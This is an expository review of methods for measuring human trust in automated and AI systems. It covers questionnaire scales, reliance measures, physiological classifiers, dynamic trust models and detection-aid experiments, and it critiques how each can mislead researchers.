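A trust scale is a set of statements, called items, that people rate, usually on five or seven points from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researcher reverses the ratings of unfavourable items, then averages all the ratings. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024), nine assessors, most of them academics or doctoral students, judged whether each draft item suited its part of Lee and See's model of trust. After their comments, the developers dropped an item on dependability and added one on integrity, leaving 21 items.

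The next check is internal consistency, meaning whether people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, its standardised form is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Alpha rises with the number of items in a questionnaire, even when their average correlation stays the same. With an average correlation of 0.5, three items give an alpha of 0.75 and twelve give 0.92. A high alpha therefore does not prove that the items measure one thing. If twelve items fall into two groups of six, with correlations of 0.8 inside each group and none between the groups, the questionnaire measures two unrelated attitudes, but its alpha is still 0.87.

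To find such groups, researchers use factor analysis, which tests how well one or more underlying attitudes could explain the pattern of answers. This is part of testing construct validity, or whether a scale measures what its makers intended. Scores should also agree with those from scales of similar attitudes, differ from those for other attitudes, and drop when people see the machine fail. They should also predict what people do with the machine, but they often do so only weakly.

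### The main questionnaires

Kohn and colleagues describe sixteen kinds of self-report measure. The table shows the best known, along with a newer scale printed in full in *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026). The newer scale has almost the same name as an older questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, but the two share no items.

| Questionnaire | Items | Typical content, in paraphrase | Items on understanding the machine? |
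|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist for Trust (Jian, Bisantz and Drury) | 12 | It is deceptive; it could do harm; it is dependable; I am confident in it | No |
| Human-Computer Trust questionnaire (Madsen and Gregor) | 25 | I understand how it behaves; it is competent; I have faith in its advice | Yes, five |
| Human-Computer Trust Scale (revised version) | 9 | It does its job well; using it is risky; it will act in my interest; the law protects me | No |
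| Trust in Automation questionnaire (Körber) | 19 | It is reliable; I understand it; its developers mean well; I trust it | Yes |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (Ullman and Malle) | 16 | It is reliable; it is skilled; it is ethical; it is sincere | No |
| Trust in Automated Systems Test, or TOAST (Wojton and colleagues) | 9 | I understand what it should do; it performs as it should | Yes |
| Single rating | 1 | How much do you trust it at this moment? | No |

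Some of these items fit an aircraft better than others. Ullman and Malle designed their measure for robots and let people skip any item that does not apply, so the officer need not rate a route planner's sincerity. In the nine-item Human-Computer Trust Scale, the only mention of understanding is about the system's interest in understanding the user.

Körber's questionnaire has a different weakness. It defines trust, much as Mayer did, as an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable, but reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires, judged that the final items do not capture that definition (*Trust in Automation (TiA)*, 2025). They gave the questionnaire 62 per cent on a checklist of good practice.

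### Understanding as part of the score

Researchers who want to know whether understanding produces trust cannot measure trust with a total score that includes understanding. Suppose a scale has nine items, four about understanding and five about performance, each rated from 1 to 7. An officer reads an explanation of how an autonomous aircraft plans its routes. Her ratings for understanding rise from 3 to 6, and her ratings for performance stay at 4. Her average rises from 3.6 to 4.9, although her opinion of the aircraft's performance has not changed.

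Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, lists seven attributes of trust and trustworthiness that he first proposed for military command systems. One is understandability, meaning that the machine reveals how and why it is doing what it does. Another is explication of intent, meaning that it tells the user what it will do next. A scale built from this list counts explanation as part of trust, so explanations raise the trust score partly by definition.

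Sheridan also gives a reason to distrust averages of any kind. How much each attribute matters depends on the machine. In the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, almost nothing matters except reliability. But a buyer may return a coffee maker that works perfectly if she cannot figure out how to use it. A scale that weights every item equally does not account for this difference.

Researchers can avoid the overlap by scoring each part of the questionnaire separately. Körber's questionnaire has a separate group of items on trust itself, and Kohn and colleagues report that earlier studies have concentrated on that group and the one on reliability. An experimenter could use the understanding items to check that people had followed an explanation, then see whether their scores on the trust items changed. Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire can be scored the same way, but researchers often average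 all 25 items, a fifth of which measure understanding, into one figure.

### Trust and distrust in the Jian checklist

The checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury is the most widely used published scale and has no items on understanding, which makes it a better choice for studies of explanation. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how the scale was developed from people's judgments about words rather than about machines. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 words by whether they had to do with trust. Another 120 students rated a revised list of 96 words, some rating how closely each word was related to trust and others rating how closely it was related to distrust. A third group compared pairs of words for similarity. The researchers then grouped the words into twelve clusters and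 wrote an item for each cluster.

Nobody in these studies rated a machine they had just used. According to the HRI Scale Database's entry on the checklist, its developers did not report how they turned words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. The reviewers also found no test of validity and noted that the clusters behind the items seem to match those for trust between people.

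Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because, in the word ratings, words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. But this shows only that students agree about the meaning of words like "honesty" and "betray". It does not rule out a person both trusting and distrusting the same machine. The officer might be confident in the aircraft's steering but suspicious of its boat detector, and so agree with some trust items and some distrust items.

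Scharowski and colleagues tested the checklist on people's opinions of AI systems. They showed 1,485 Americans two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems performed well and the other badly. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing.

A model that treated distrust and trust as opposite ends of one scale fitted the answers poorly. It scored 0.157 on a common index of misfit, which should be below 0.06. A model that separated trust from distrust scored 0.103, which is still too high, but it met the standard on two other indices. Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this with the −0.95 from the word study, but the two figures are not really comparable because the word study compared average ratings of words.

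People's feelings provided further evidence that trust and distrust are separate. Trust had a correlation of 0.41 with positive feelings and distrust one of only −0.17, whereas exact opposites would have had correlations of the same size. However, the trust items are all positive statements and the distrust items are all negative. Scharowski and colleagues concede that people may misread or skip over negative statements, which could make one attitude look like two. The correlations do not rule this out, because some people give high ratings to whatever they are asked. This habit would strengthen the correlation of positive feelings with trust and weaken the one with distrust.

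Whatever the cause, it is sensible to report the two scores separately, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend. An explanation might ease the officer's suspicion that the aircraft has a hidden fault without making her more confident in its routes. A combined score would show a modest rise in trust and hide the fact that only her suspicion had changed.

Another criticism is that the checklist overstates people's trust. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that its scores were skewed towards the positive, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The bias is a serious problem when a study gives the checklist to one group and concludes from a high average that people trust the machine. It matters less when an experimenter compares two groups, since it should affect both, unless scores are already too high for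 an explanation to raise them. The checklist can register low trust. In the experiment with the videos, average trust on the seven-point scale was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one.

### Home-made questions and late answers

According to Kohn and colleagues, researchers most commonly measure trust with a scale they made up themselves, often a single question about how much the person trusts the system. Nobody has checked most of these scales, and differences in wording make it hard to compare studies. If one team asks whether a robot is reliable and another asks whether people feel comfortable with it, explanations could appear to work in one study and fail in the other only because the questions differ.

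Using a published scale does not solve the problem if researchers rewrite it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the original items, for example by changing "system" to "artificial intelligence". The *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examined how researchers have used the Jian checklist, warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated scale. Even a one-word change needs to be tested, because people may judge an "artificial intelligence" differently from a "system".

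A large advantage of single questions is that people can answer them many times. For *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did a memory task with an automated adviser. In each of 40 rounds, they picked out an image they had seen before, received the adviser's recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust on a sliding scale. Their ratings shifted partly in response to the round's outcome. Most earlier studies had given people a questionnaire only at the end.

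A questionnaire given only at the end can miss changes in trust along the way. Suppose two officers each supervise 40 decisions by the patrol aircraft and rate their trust in it out of 100. The first officer's rating stays at 60 throughout. The second's is 90 for the first 30 decisions, falls to 20 after a bad mistake, and climbs steadily back to 60 by the end. Both would give 60 on a final questionnaire, although the second officer's average over the patrol was about 78. Kohn and colleagues favour repeated ratings because they can show these changes. Some researchers make the ratings easier to give by asking only whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

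Asking people about their trust repeatedly during a task interrupts them each time and may affect how well they do it. Waiting until the end avoids interruptions, but people may misremember how they felt. Researchers also cannot calculate internal consistency from a single question. Kohn and colleagues suggest taking the single question from a longer, validated scale. They point out that single ratings of mental workload have done as well as much longer surveys, but nobody had yet shown the same for trust in automation.

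Longer scales can follow trust over weeks instead of minutes. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. They read about it in the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their scores on the Jian checklist rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Because they had all read the manual beforehand, the later rise probably came from experience, but the study had no comparison group to confirm this. As their trust grew, the drivers also tended to forget any limitations in the manual that they never met on the road.

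### Chatbots, and how much trust is too much

Researchers have developed new trust scales for language models, the systems behind chatbots, and these scales have new faults. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 Americans and produced a scale of six items in two groups, closeness and reliance. Respondents rate, for example, whether they share worries about their wellbeing with the model, how much time they spend on their prompts, and whether they trust it over other people. The researchers use "reliance" to mean a reasoned attitude, and they did not record anyone's behavior.

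The scale does well on the usual statistics, with alphas of 0.89 and 0.78 and an excellent fit, but its content is less convincing. One item says that, despite trusting the results overall, the user always has the last word. The full statement describes caution, yet people who agreed with it tended to score high on trust, perhaps because they reacted only to the opening clause. De Duro and colleagues kept this item but dropped another, on whether the models work competently and without making things up, because it did not belong clearly to either group. The scale therefore has no item on whether the answers are accurate.

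People who had used language models also scored far higher on trust than people who had not, by 14.6 points to 7.4. The non-users' score was close to the lowest possible total of 6, and much of the gap may come from asking them about habits they could not have, such as spending time improving their prompts.

Mayer's three grounds for trust have also proved hard to separate when people rate chatbots. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item scale based on his model and found a correlation of 0.966 between answers about benevolence and integrity, so the items in each group had more in common with the other group than with one another. The study merged the two into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate. De Duro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between closeness and reliance but kept them separate, mainly because theory distinguishes emotional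 trust from reasoned trust. When correlations are this high, the number of kinds of trust a study reports depends on the researchers' theory.

None of these scores shows whether people trust a system too much. Beltrão and colleagues tried to set cut-offs for the nine-item Human-Computer Trust Scale. They showed short videos about police facial recognition to 711 people and about paying by face to 227, then compared scale scores with plain descriptions such as "I trust it moderately". They propose that an average of 2.30 or less on the five-point scale means undertrust and 3.61 or more means overtrust.

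These cut-offs take no account of how good the system is. Overtrust depends on the machine as well as the person, so no cut-off can identify it from the questionnaire alone. Someone who agrees with every favourable item and disagrees with both risk items, without feeling strongly about any of them, scores 4.0 and counts as overtrusting, even if the system is excellent. Beltrão and colleagues say that the ranges are a first guide and that users of the scale must interpret them in context.

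Kohn and colleagues describe a scale by Schaefer in which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in certain ways, and researchers can compare these estimates with the machine's record. The officer, for example, expected the patrol aircraft to choose good routes on 78 out of 100 clear nights and 72 out of 100 icy ones. His estimate was 17 too low for clear weather and 17 too high for ice. These answers measure his beliefs about the aircraft, but he might still be unwilling to leave it alone on a clear night.

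## Measuring trust by behaviour and bodily signals

Researchers can study trust without asking people about it, by recording what they do with a machine or how their bodies react to it. Neither method measures trust directly, because a person can follow a machine she distrusts, and her palms can sweat for reasons unrelated to the machine.

### What people do with the machine

Kohn and colleagues list nine behavioural measures, ranging from how often people agree with a machine to how much money they stake on it in economic games. The table defines six that matter for research on explanations and gives, for each, a cause other than trust that could produce the same behaviour.

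| Measure | What the researcher counts | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | The share of all cases in which the person's final decision matches the machine's advice | She would have decided the same way without the advice |
| Switch rate | Of the cases in which her first answer differed from the machine's, the share in which she changed to its answer | She has little confidence in her own judgement |
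| Overreliance | The share of the machine's wrong answers that she accepts | Her workload leaves no time to check |
| Underreliance | The share of the machine's right answers that she rejects | Her orders require her to steer by hand |
| Time to intervene | How long she lets the machine carry on before taking over | She was busy with another task |
| Frequency of checking | How often she looks at the machine's display or data | Her orders require a check every ten minutes |

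Definitions vary between studies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments with AI advisers, defines the switch rate as a share of all decisions. This gives a lower figure for people who seldom disagree with the machine initially.

Self-confidence can affect every measure in the table. Drawing on work by Lee and Moray, Kohn and colleagues describe a rule that operators rely on a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Suppose a coastguard officer rates her trust in the patrol aircraft's steering at 70 out of 100 and her confidence in her own at 80, so she steers by hand. Her colleague rates the aircraft at 50 and himself at 40, so he lets it steer. He relies on the aircraft more than she does, even though he trusts it less.

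*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a similar split among students who could turn to human experts or AI systems. In interviews and think-aloud sessions, the students showed more trust in the experts but relied more on the AI, apparently because asking a person was socially harder. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* finds that trust and reliance generally rise together, but the strength of this link varies widely. It cites evidence that the link is stronger when autonomous military systems are more complex and the situation is less familiar. This fits Lee and See's view that trust guides people most when they cannot fully understand the machine.

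An experimenter can control for many of these other causes by randomly assigning who receives explanations. Workload, orders and self-confidence should then be about equal in the two groups, so they should not explain a difference between them. But random assignment does not remove causes that the explanation itself creates. An officer who receives two lines of text with every change of course may look at the screen more often and take over later simply because she has more to read. A researcher could mistake the extra glances for distrust and the later takeover for trust.

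### Two users with the same agreement rate

The agreement rate is easy to calculate but also easy to misread. In an experiment reported in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), people made 15 either-or decisions with advice from an AI that was wrong in 4 of them. Suppose two users, Asha and Ben, each follow the advice 13 times.

Asha accepts 10 of the 11 right answers and 3 of the 4 wrong ones. She scores 11 out of 15, because rejecting a wrong answer also counts as correct. Ben accepts all 11 right answers and 2 of the wrong ones, so he scores 13.

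Asha and Ben both have an agreement rate of 87 per cent, but Asha's overreliance is 75 per cent and her underreliance 9 per cent, while Ben's are 50 per cent and zero. Asha made 11 correct decisions, the same number she would have made by accepting every answer without looking at the cases. If an explanation taught her to choose as Ben does, she would make two more correct decisions, but a researcher who recorded only agreement would report that the explanation had no effect.

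Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions. Accuracy would distinguish Asha from Ben, but it would not show how the machine had influenced them. Even overreliance shows this only partly, because a person can independently make the same mistake as the machine. Suppose Asha writes down her own answers before seeing the advice, and two of the three wrong answers she accepts are ones she had already chosen. The machine then misled her only once.

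Ten of the experiments use two measures, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that take account of a person's first answer. *Relative self-reliance* measures how often a person kept her answer when she was right at first and the machine was wrong. Asha kept her answer in one of two such cases, so her score is 50 per cent. *Relative AI reliance* measures how often a person changed to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the machine was right. Neither measure covers cases in which the person's first answer and the machine's advice were both wrong, although advice that confirms a mistake may well stop someone from noticing it.

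Researchers can use these measures, or the switch rate as defined in the table, only if people answer before they see the advice. Spillner and colleagues tested how this requirement affects people's behaviour.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Spillner and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the results of 298. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 students, they saw grades, exam results, family background and tuition debts, and judged whether the student would graduate or drop out. An AI system offered a prediction, but the participant made the final decision. Participants learned how many answers were right only at the end.

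The AI was a simulation. Real machine learning models predicted the outcomes with more than 95 per cent accuracy, while people in a pilot study reached 70 per cent. The researchers wanted an adviser about as good as its users, because people could accept every answer from a much better one. They therefore fixed the AI's answers in advance, with 11 right and 4 wrong.

In the one-step workflow, 152 people saw the prediction immediately. In the two-step workflow, 146 people decided first, then saw the prediction and could change their minds. About half of each group also received an explanation, which listed the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction and highlighted them in red or green.

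Afterwards everyone completed a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire, without the items on understanding that can inflate its total.

Reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35) and the switch rate. Squaring 0.25 gives the share of variation that reported trust has in common with each rate, about 6 per cent. Spillner and colleagues note that two measures of the same thing should have a correlation above 0.7, or at least 0.5, and conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct.

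They are probably right, but the figure may exaggerate how far the two diverge. An agreement rate based on 15 decisions is a rough estimate of anyone's usual behaviour. If all the participants had the same tendency to follow the AI, chance alone would still give their rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 12.5. Random variation this large weakens any correlation, so a longer test might show a closer link between what people say and what they do.

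The agreement and switch rates had a much higher correlation, of 0.70. They diverged for people whose first answers usually matched the AI's, because these people could agree with it nearly all the time and still keep their own answer whenever it contradicted them. On average, participants in the two-step workflow changed their answer in 35 per cent of disagreements.

The two-step workflow increased overreliance, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 1.6 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.46). For example, someone who would accept 45 per cent of wrong answers in the one-step workflow would accept about 56 per cent in the two-step workflow. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. In one study, veterinary radiologists who recorded their own reading first were less likely to agree with the AI. Spillner and colleagues think their participants became more open to a second opinion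 after taking time over a case.

Asking people for a first answer before showing them the system's advice can change how much they rely on it. A switch rate from a two-step experiment therefore may not predict what people will do with a system that gives its advice immediately.

Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance or, in the final analysis, on agreement. They affected reported trust in opposite directions in the two workflows. The table gives average reported trust on a five-point scale.

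| | Advice shown immediately | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| With explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Without explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |

Explanations lowered trust by 0.16 points when people saw the advice immediately and raised it by 0.14 when they answered first. The researchers would have found almost no difference if they had pooled the two workflows, and could have reported either a rise or a fall in trust if they had tested only one, depending on which they chose. These effects are small, and all the factors in the analysis together accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation in reported trust. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much as the others.

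Overall, participants got 73 per cent of their final answers right, the same as the AI. They also agreed with the AI 73 per cent of the time on average. Together, these figures imply that a typical participant accepted about 9 of the AI's 11 right answers and 2 of its 4 wrong ones, so the two mistakes she caught only made up for the two right answers she rejected.

The explanations were poorly suited to catching mistakes because they listed the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction, even when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations could not reveal systematic weaknesses in the AI, and that the participants' choices had no real consequences. Their results are stronger evidence that trust and reliance should be measured separately than that explanations in general do not help.

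### Eyes, skin and brain

*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can both choose to rely on a machine even though only one of them thinks it is trustworthy. Researchers hope that bodily signals will show the difference. They can also measure these signals continuously, without interrupting the task to ask questions.

An eye tracker uses cameras, usually with infrared light, to work out where a person is looking. Researchers measure how often and for how long the person looks at a display or the road. Walker and colleagues cite a study in which Hergeth and colleagues found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust in automated driving and how often they monitored it. But people can look at the same thing for different reasons. An officer may stare at the aircraft's video because she doubts its boat detector, or because the detector has just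 found a boat.

Skin conductance sensors pass a tiny current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers. Emotional arousal makes people sweat, and sweat helps skin conduct electricity, so the reading rises. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* cites evidence that lower conductance goes with greater trust, perhaps because people who trust a machine are calmer and have less to think about. A hot cabin or a boat in distress would also raise the reading.

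Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes within milliseconds but is poor at showing where in the brain they happen. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy, or fNIRS, shines light through the skull and measures how much the blood absorbs, which varies with the oxygen it carries. It locates activity more precisely than EEG but reacts more slowly, because blood flow takes seconds to change. Both reach only the outer part of the brain, but people can wear the sensors while they work, unlike an MRI scanner.

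Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, reviewed 11 studies that tried to change people's trust in a machine while recording their brain activity. Eight used EEG, three used MRI and none used fNIRS, which Hopko and Mehta recommend for future work. In the EEG studies that varied the machine's reliability, activity near the top of the head, towards the front, increased when trust was lower. In one of those studies, the response was strongest when a usually reliable machine made a mistake.

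That pattern could just as well reflect surprise. An officer who has seen the aircraft choose well for a month will be startled by a bad turn, even if she still trusts it afterwards. Studies that varied something other than reliability found the activity in less consistent places, and Hopko and Mehta warn that the signals may reflect only the influence of reliability. They also warn that heavier workload tends to accompany lower trust, so a study that does not control for workload may be measuring workload instead of trust. Most of the studies were small, exploratory and tightly controlled.

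### Training a classifier on the signals

Researchers who want a running estimate of trust usually train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled recordings how to sort new ones into categories. They record signals from people working with a machine and cut the recordings into short stretches. From each stretch they calculate features, such as the strength of certain brain rhythms or the height of the peaks in skin conductance. They label each stretch "trust" or "distrust", and the program searches for combinations of features that separate the two. Finally, they test the program on recordings that were not used to train it.

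*Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020) describes an early classifier by Hu and colleagues, which used the ten most useful features from EEG and skin conductance. It notes that these ten probably would not suit everyone, because the EEG features that matter vary substantially between people. In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (2018), Akash, Hu and colleagues asked people to decide whether to accept alerts from an obstacle detector that was either always right or right half the time. They compared classifiers that used a general set of features with classifiers that used a set chosen for each person. The personalised classifiers were more accurate on average but took longer to train. A navy monitoring its crews this way might have to calibrate the system for every sailor.

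A more basic difficulty is labelling the training data. A program can learn to recognise boats from photographs in which somebody has marked them, but nobody can look at a brain recording and mark the trust. Researchers therefore usually ask the person, and Hopko and Mehta report that many studies check their signals against questionnaires. A classifier trained on the answers can at best reproduce them, along with the questionnaire's faults, so if the questionnaire mixes understanding with trust, the classifier will too.

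Researchers can avoid questionnaires by labelling data "trust" when the machine was reliable and "distrust" when it was unreliable. But this assumes that everyone's trust follows the machine's reliability, which is often what the study set out to test. Researchers can instead base the labels on whether people followed the machine's advice, but people can rely on a machine for reasons other than trust.

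Even a fairly accurate classifier could mislead a crew. Suppose one correctly identifies 75 per cent of moments of trust and 75 per cent of moments of distrust, and the officer distrusts the aircraft in 10 of every 100 moments. On average, the classifier will flag 7.5 of those 10 moments, but also 22.5 of the 90 in which she trusts the aircraft, so three out of four warnings of distrust will be false.

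Some defence contractors want to use such classifiers in military machines. *A Multi-Domain Robotic Teammate Framework* (Scielzo and Kocak, 2021), written at CAE and L3Harris, proposes that these machines estimate a crew's trust from biometric sensors and use the estimate to decide how much information to display. It also calls explainable AI a "necessary requirement" for trust in human-machine teams. The paper does not test this claim, and it comes from companies in the business. The design would also depend heavily on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier mistook the stress of a rescue for distrust, the machine could show the officer more information when she had little time to read it.

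### Estimating trust from moment to moment

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* argues that behaviour is more practical for tracking trust outside the laboratory, because questionnaires interrupt the work and bodily signals usually need special hardware. But there may be no behaviour to observe while a person has no decision to make. Mathematical models can fill these gaps by calculating how trust should change between actions.

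*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) built such a model from an experiment with 51 people. Each participant supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across, and chose how far the robots spread out. A wide formation moved faster, but a narrow one was better at confirming survivors. Participants also did subtraction problems for extra points.

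Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before each session, then reported during the search whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Each rise or fall moved their score by five points out of 100. If someone made no report for 45 seconds, the simulation paused.

In its simplest form, the model's equation for updating trust is

T[k+1] = A × T[k] + B × P[k] + G

T[k] is trust at step k, on a scale from 0 to 100. P[k] is the robots' recent rate of finding survivors, minus a baseline calculated from the whole session so far. A determines how much trust carries over to the next step, B determines how strongly performance changes trust, and G is a constant that raises or lowers trust at each step. The model uses different values of A, B and G depending on whether performance is above or below the baseline, so trust can fall faster than it rises. Extra rules keep trust within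 the scale.

In a simplified example, let A be 1 and G be 0, and let P be 1 after a good stretch of searching and −1 after a bad one. Suppose B is 4 for good stretches and 10 for bad ones. If a supervisor's trust starts at 60, three good stretches raise it to 72, and one bad stretch then lowers it to 62.

One equation in the model calculates trust from what the robots do. A second predicts the supervisor's setting for the formation from her current trust. With both equations, a computer can estimate trust from behaviour. It predicts her trust and the setting she would choose at that level of trust, then corrects its estimate of her trust if she chooses a different setting. Williams and colleagues plan to build a trust estimator into the robots so that the robots can adjust their behaviour to the supervisor.

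However, the supervisor's setting is weak evidence of trust in this task, because she has to widen or narrow the formation as conditions change and survivors turn up, regardless of how much she trusts the robots. The officer's decision to take control of the patrol aircraft would be better evidence, although she too might have a reason unrelated to trust, such as orders.

Williams and colleagues fitted the equation to each person's first session and tested it on the second. They sorted people into three groups. About 59 per cent were "ambivalent", with trust that rose and fell at similar rates, 33 per cent were "pessimistic", with trust that fell quickly and recovered slowly, and 8 per cent were "optimistic", with the reverse pattern. Judged by largest error, the group models predicted the second session better than a single model for everyone, and the models for pessimists and optimists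 also did better than models fitted to each individual. This was probably because people behaved differently in the two sessions and the individual models were fitted too closely to the first.

Some of the fitted values are hard to interpret as reactions to performance. For the pessimists, B is negative, so the equation predicts slightly lower trust when the robots do better. A is close to 1 for every group, so trust usually changes little from one step to the next. The equation may capture the general drift in people's reports more than their response to the robots.

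The model also learned from people's own reports of trust, as most classifiers do, so it cannot be more accurate about trust than those reports. It has no term for explanations. A researcher could add one, show explanations at random moments, and see whether trust then changes by more than the robots' performance predicts. This would help separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the robots' track record, which builds up at the same time.

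### Whether reliance can stand in for trust

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, complain that research on calibration has blurred the difference between trust and reliance by defining them separately but measuring them in largely the same way. Researchers typically vary how trustworthy a machine is, count how often people follow it, and treat the count as a test of whether trust is appropriate.

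Reliance can be a misleading measure of trust when a person is following orders. Suppose a commander orders an officer to leave the aircraft alone in clear weather and steer by hand in ice. Her reliance would closely follow the aircraft's capability, so a researcher who did not know about the orders would report that her trust was well calibrated, even though she might distrust the aircraft in all weathers or have no opinion of it.

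Raees and Papangelis propose studying reliance as behaviour in its own right, rather than presenting it as a measure of trust. Safety depends on whether people follow wrong advice or reject right advice, and an experimenter can count both errors without knowing how anyone feels. On this view, the researcher should claim only that the officer under orders relies on the aircraft appropriately.

This answers the objection for studies of whether explanations help people rely on a machine at the right times, but not for studies of whether people need an explanation before they can trust it. The officer's behaviour doesn't settle that second question. To study it, researchers need participants who are free to refuse the machine, and should ask them about their trust as well as watch what they do.

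Researchers who count mistakes also need a fair standard, because even an officer whose trust is perfectly calibrated will sometimes accept a bad choice that she cannot tell from a good one. Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024 comparing people with an ideal user, who knows how serious each kind of mistake is and revises her beliefs by the rules of probability. Under this standard, accepting such a choice does not count as an error by the officer.

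Benk and Sokol reply that this works only when the problem is already well defined. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail who asks an AI tool for advice as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The path has no trees for shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The advice was accurate and she was right to believe it, but whether she should have followed it depends on how she weighed speed against shelter, and on whether she should have turned back.

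They accept that calibration is useful for narrower problems, and parts of the coastal patrol are narrow enough. A researcher can compare the boat detector's answers with the boats that were really there. It is much harder to say whether the aircraft was right to skip the far end of the coast to save fuel, since that depends on how important each stretch of water is to the coastguard. Until somebody settles that, a researcher cannot say whether an officer who accepted the decision was relying on the aircraft too much.

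## Experiments with detection aids and robot teammates

Detection tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a soldier, suit experiments on trust because every decision has a right answer. A researcher can give people an automated aid, explain it to some of them, and count how often they accept the aid's wrong answers and reject its right ones. Some of the best-known experiments of this kind took place around 2000 at Cameron University in Oklahoma.

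### The camouflaged soldier

In the task that Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe in *A Framework of Automation Use*, students looked at about 200 slides of the land at Fort Sill, each for three-quarters of a second. About half the slides showed a soldier in some degree of camouflage. The researchers told the students that a computer routine scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. The routine displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one, and the students then took as long as they liked to give their own answer.

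*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* gives the results for 91 students, who worked either alone or with an aid that was right about 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Students with the aid made a mistake on 27 per cent of the slides it got wrong and 13 per cent of those it got right. The researchers concluded that overreliance was more common than underreliance, however reliable the aid was.

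That is true of the rates, but a good aid gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so students have more right answers to reject. The table shows what would happen if ten students each saw 200 slides and the same two rates held at every level of reliability. The table is a rough guide, because the researchers estimated the rates from the students' confidence ratings as well as their answers.

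| Aid's accuracy | Aid's mistakes in 2,000 slides | Mistakes the students accept | Right answers the students reject | Students' total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 54 | 234 | 288 |
| 75% | 500 | 135 | 195 | 330 |
| 60% | 800 | 216 | 156 | 372 |

With the best aid, the students would have made fewer mistakes if they had always accepted its answer. Underreliance was their bigger problem, even though their rate of overreliance was twice as high.

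In other experiments with the same slides, students gave their own answers before they saw the aid's. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly selected slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Before choosing, some learned how many mistakes they and the aid had made. Even among students who learned that the aid had done far better, 81 per cent chose their own answers. When asked to justify such choices, only 23 per cent of participants in one of the experiments wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

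Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. They argue that people rely on advice they see first and neglect advice they see afterwards. Spillner and colleagues found the opposite with their student support task, where answering first increased overreliance. The Fort Sill experiments also differed in the choice students made. In one, students decided on each slide whether to follow the aid, while in the others they made a single choice for ten slides. Someone might accept advice on a difficult slide but not want to rely on the aid for all ten.

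### Explaining why the aid makes mistakes

The experiments most often cited in favour of explanation came next. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with Cameron students and the same kind of slides. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who received this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

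The students' initial trust is evidence against the claim that people cannot trust a machine until somebody explains it. The later results support the narrower claim that an explanation can preserve trust once people have seen a machine fail. A student who sees the aid mark an empty hillside "present" may conclude that the aid is broken. If she knows that a shadow can produce the same contrast as a soldier, she can understand the mistake and keep using the aid.

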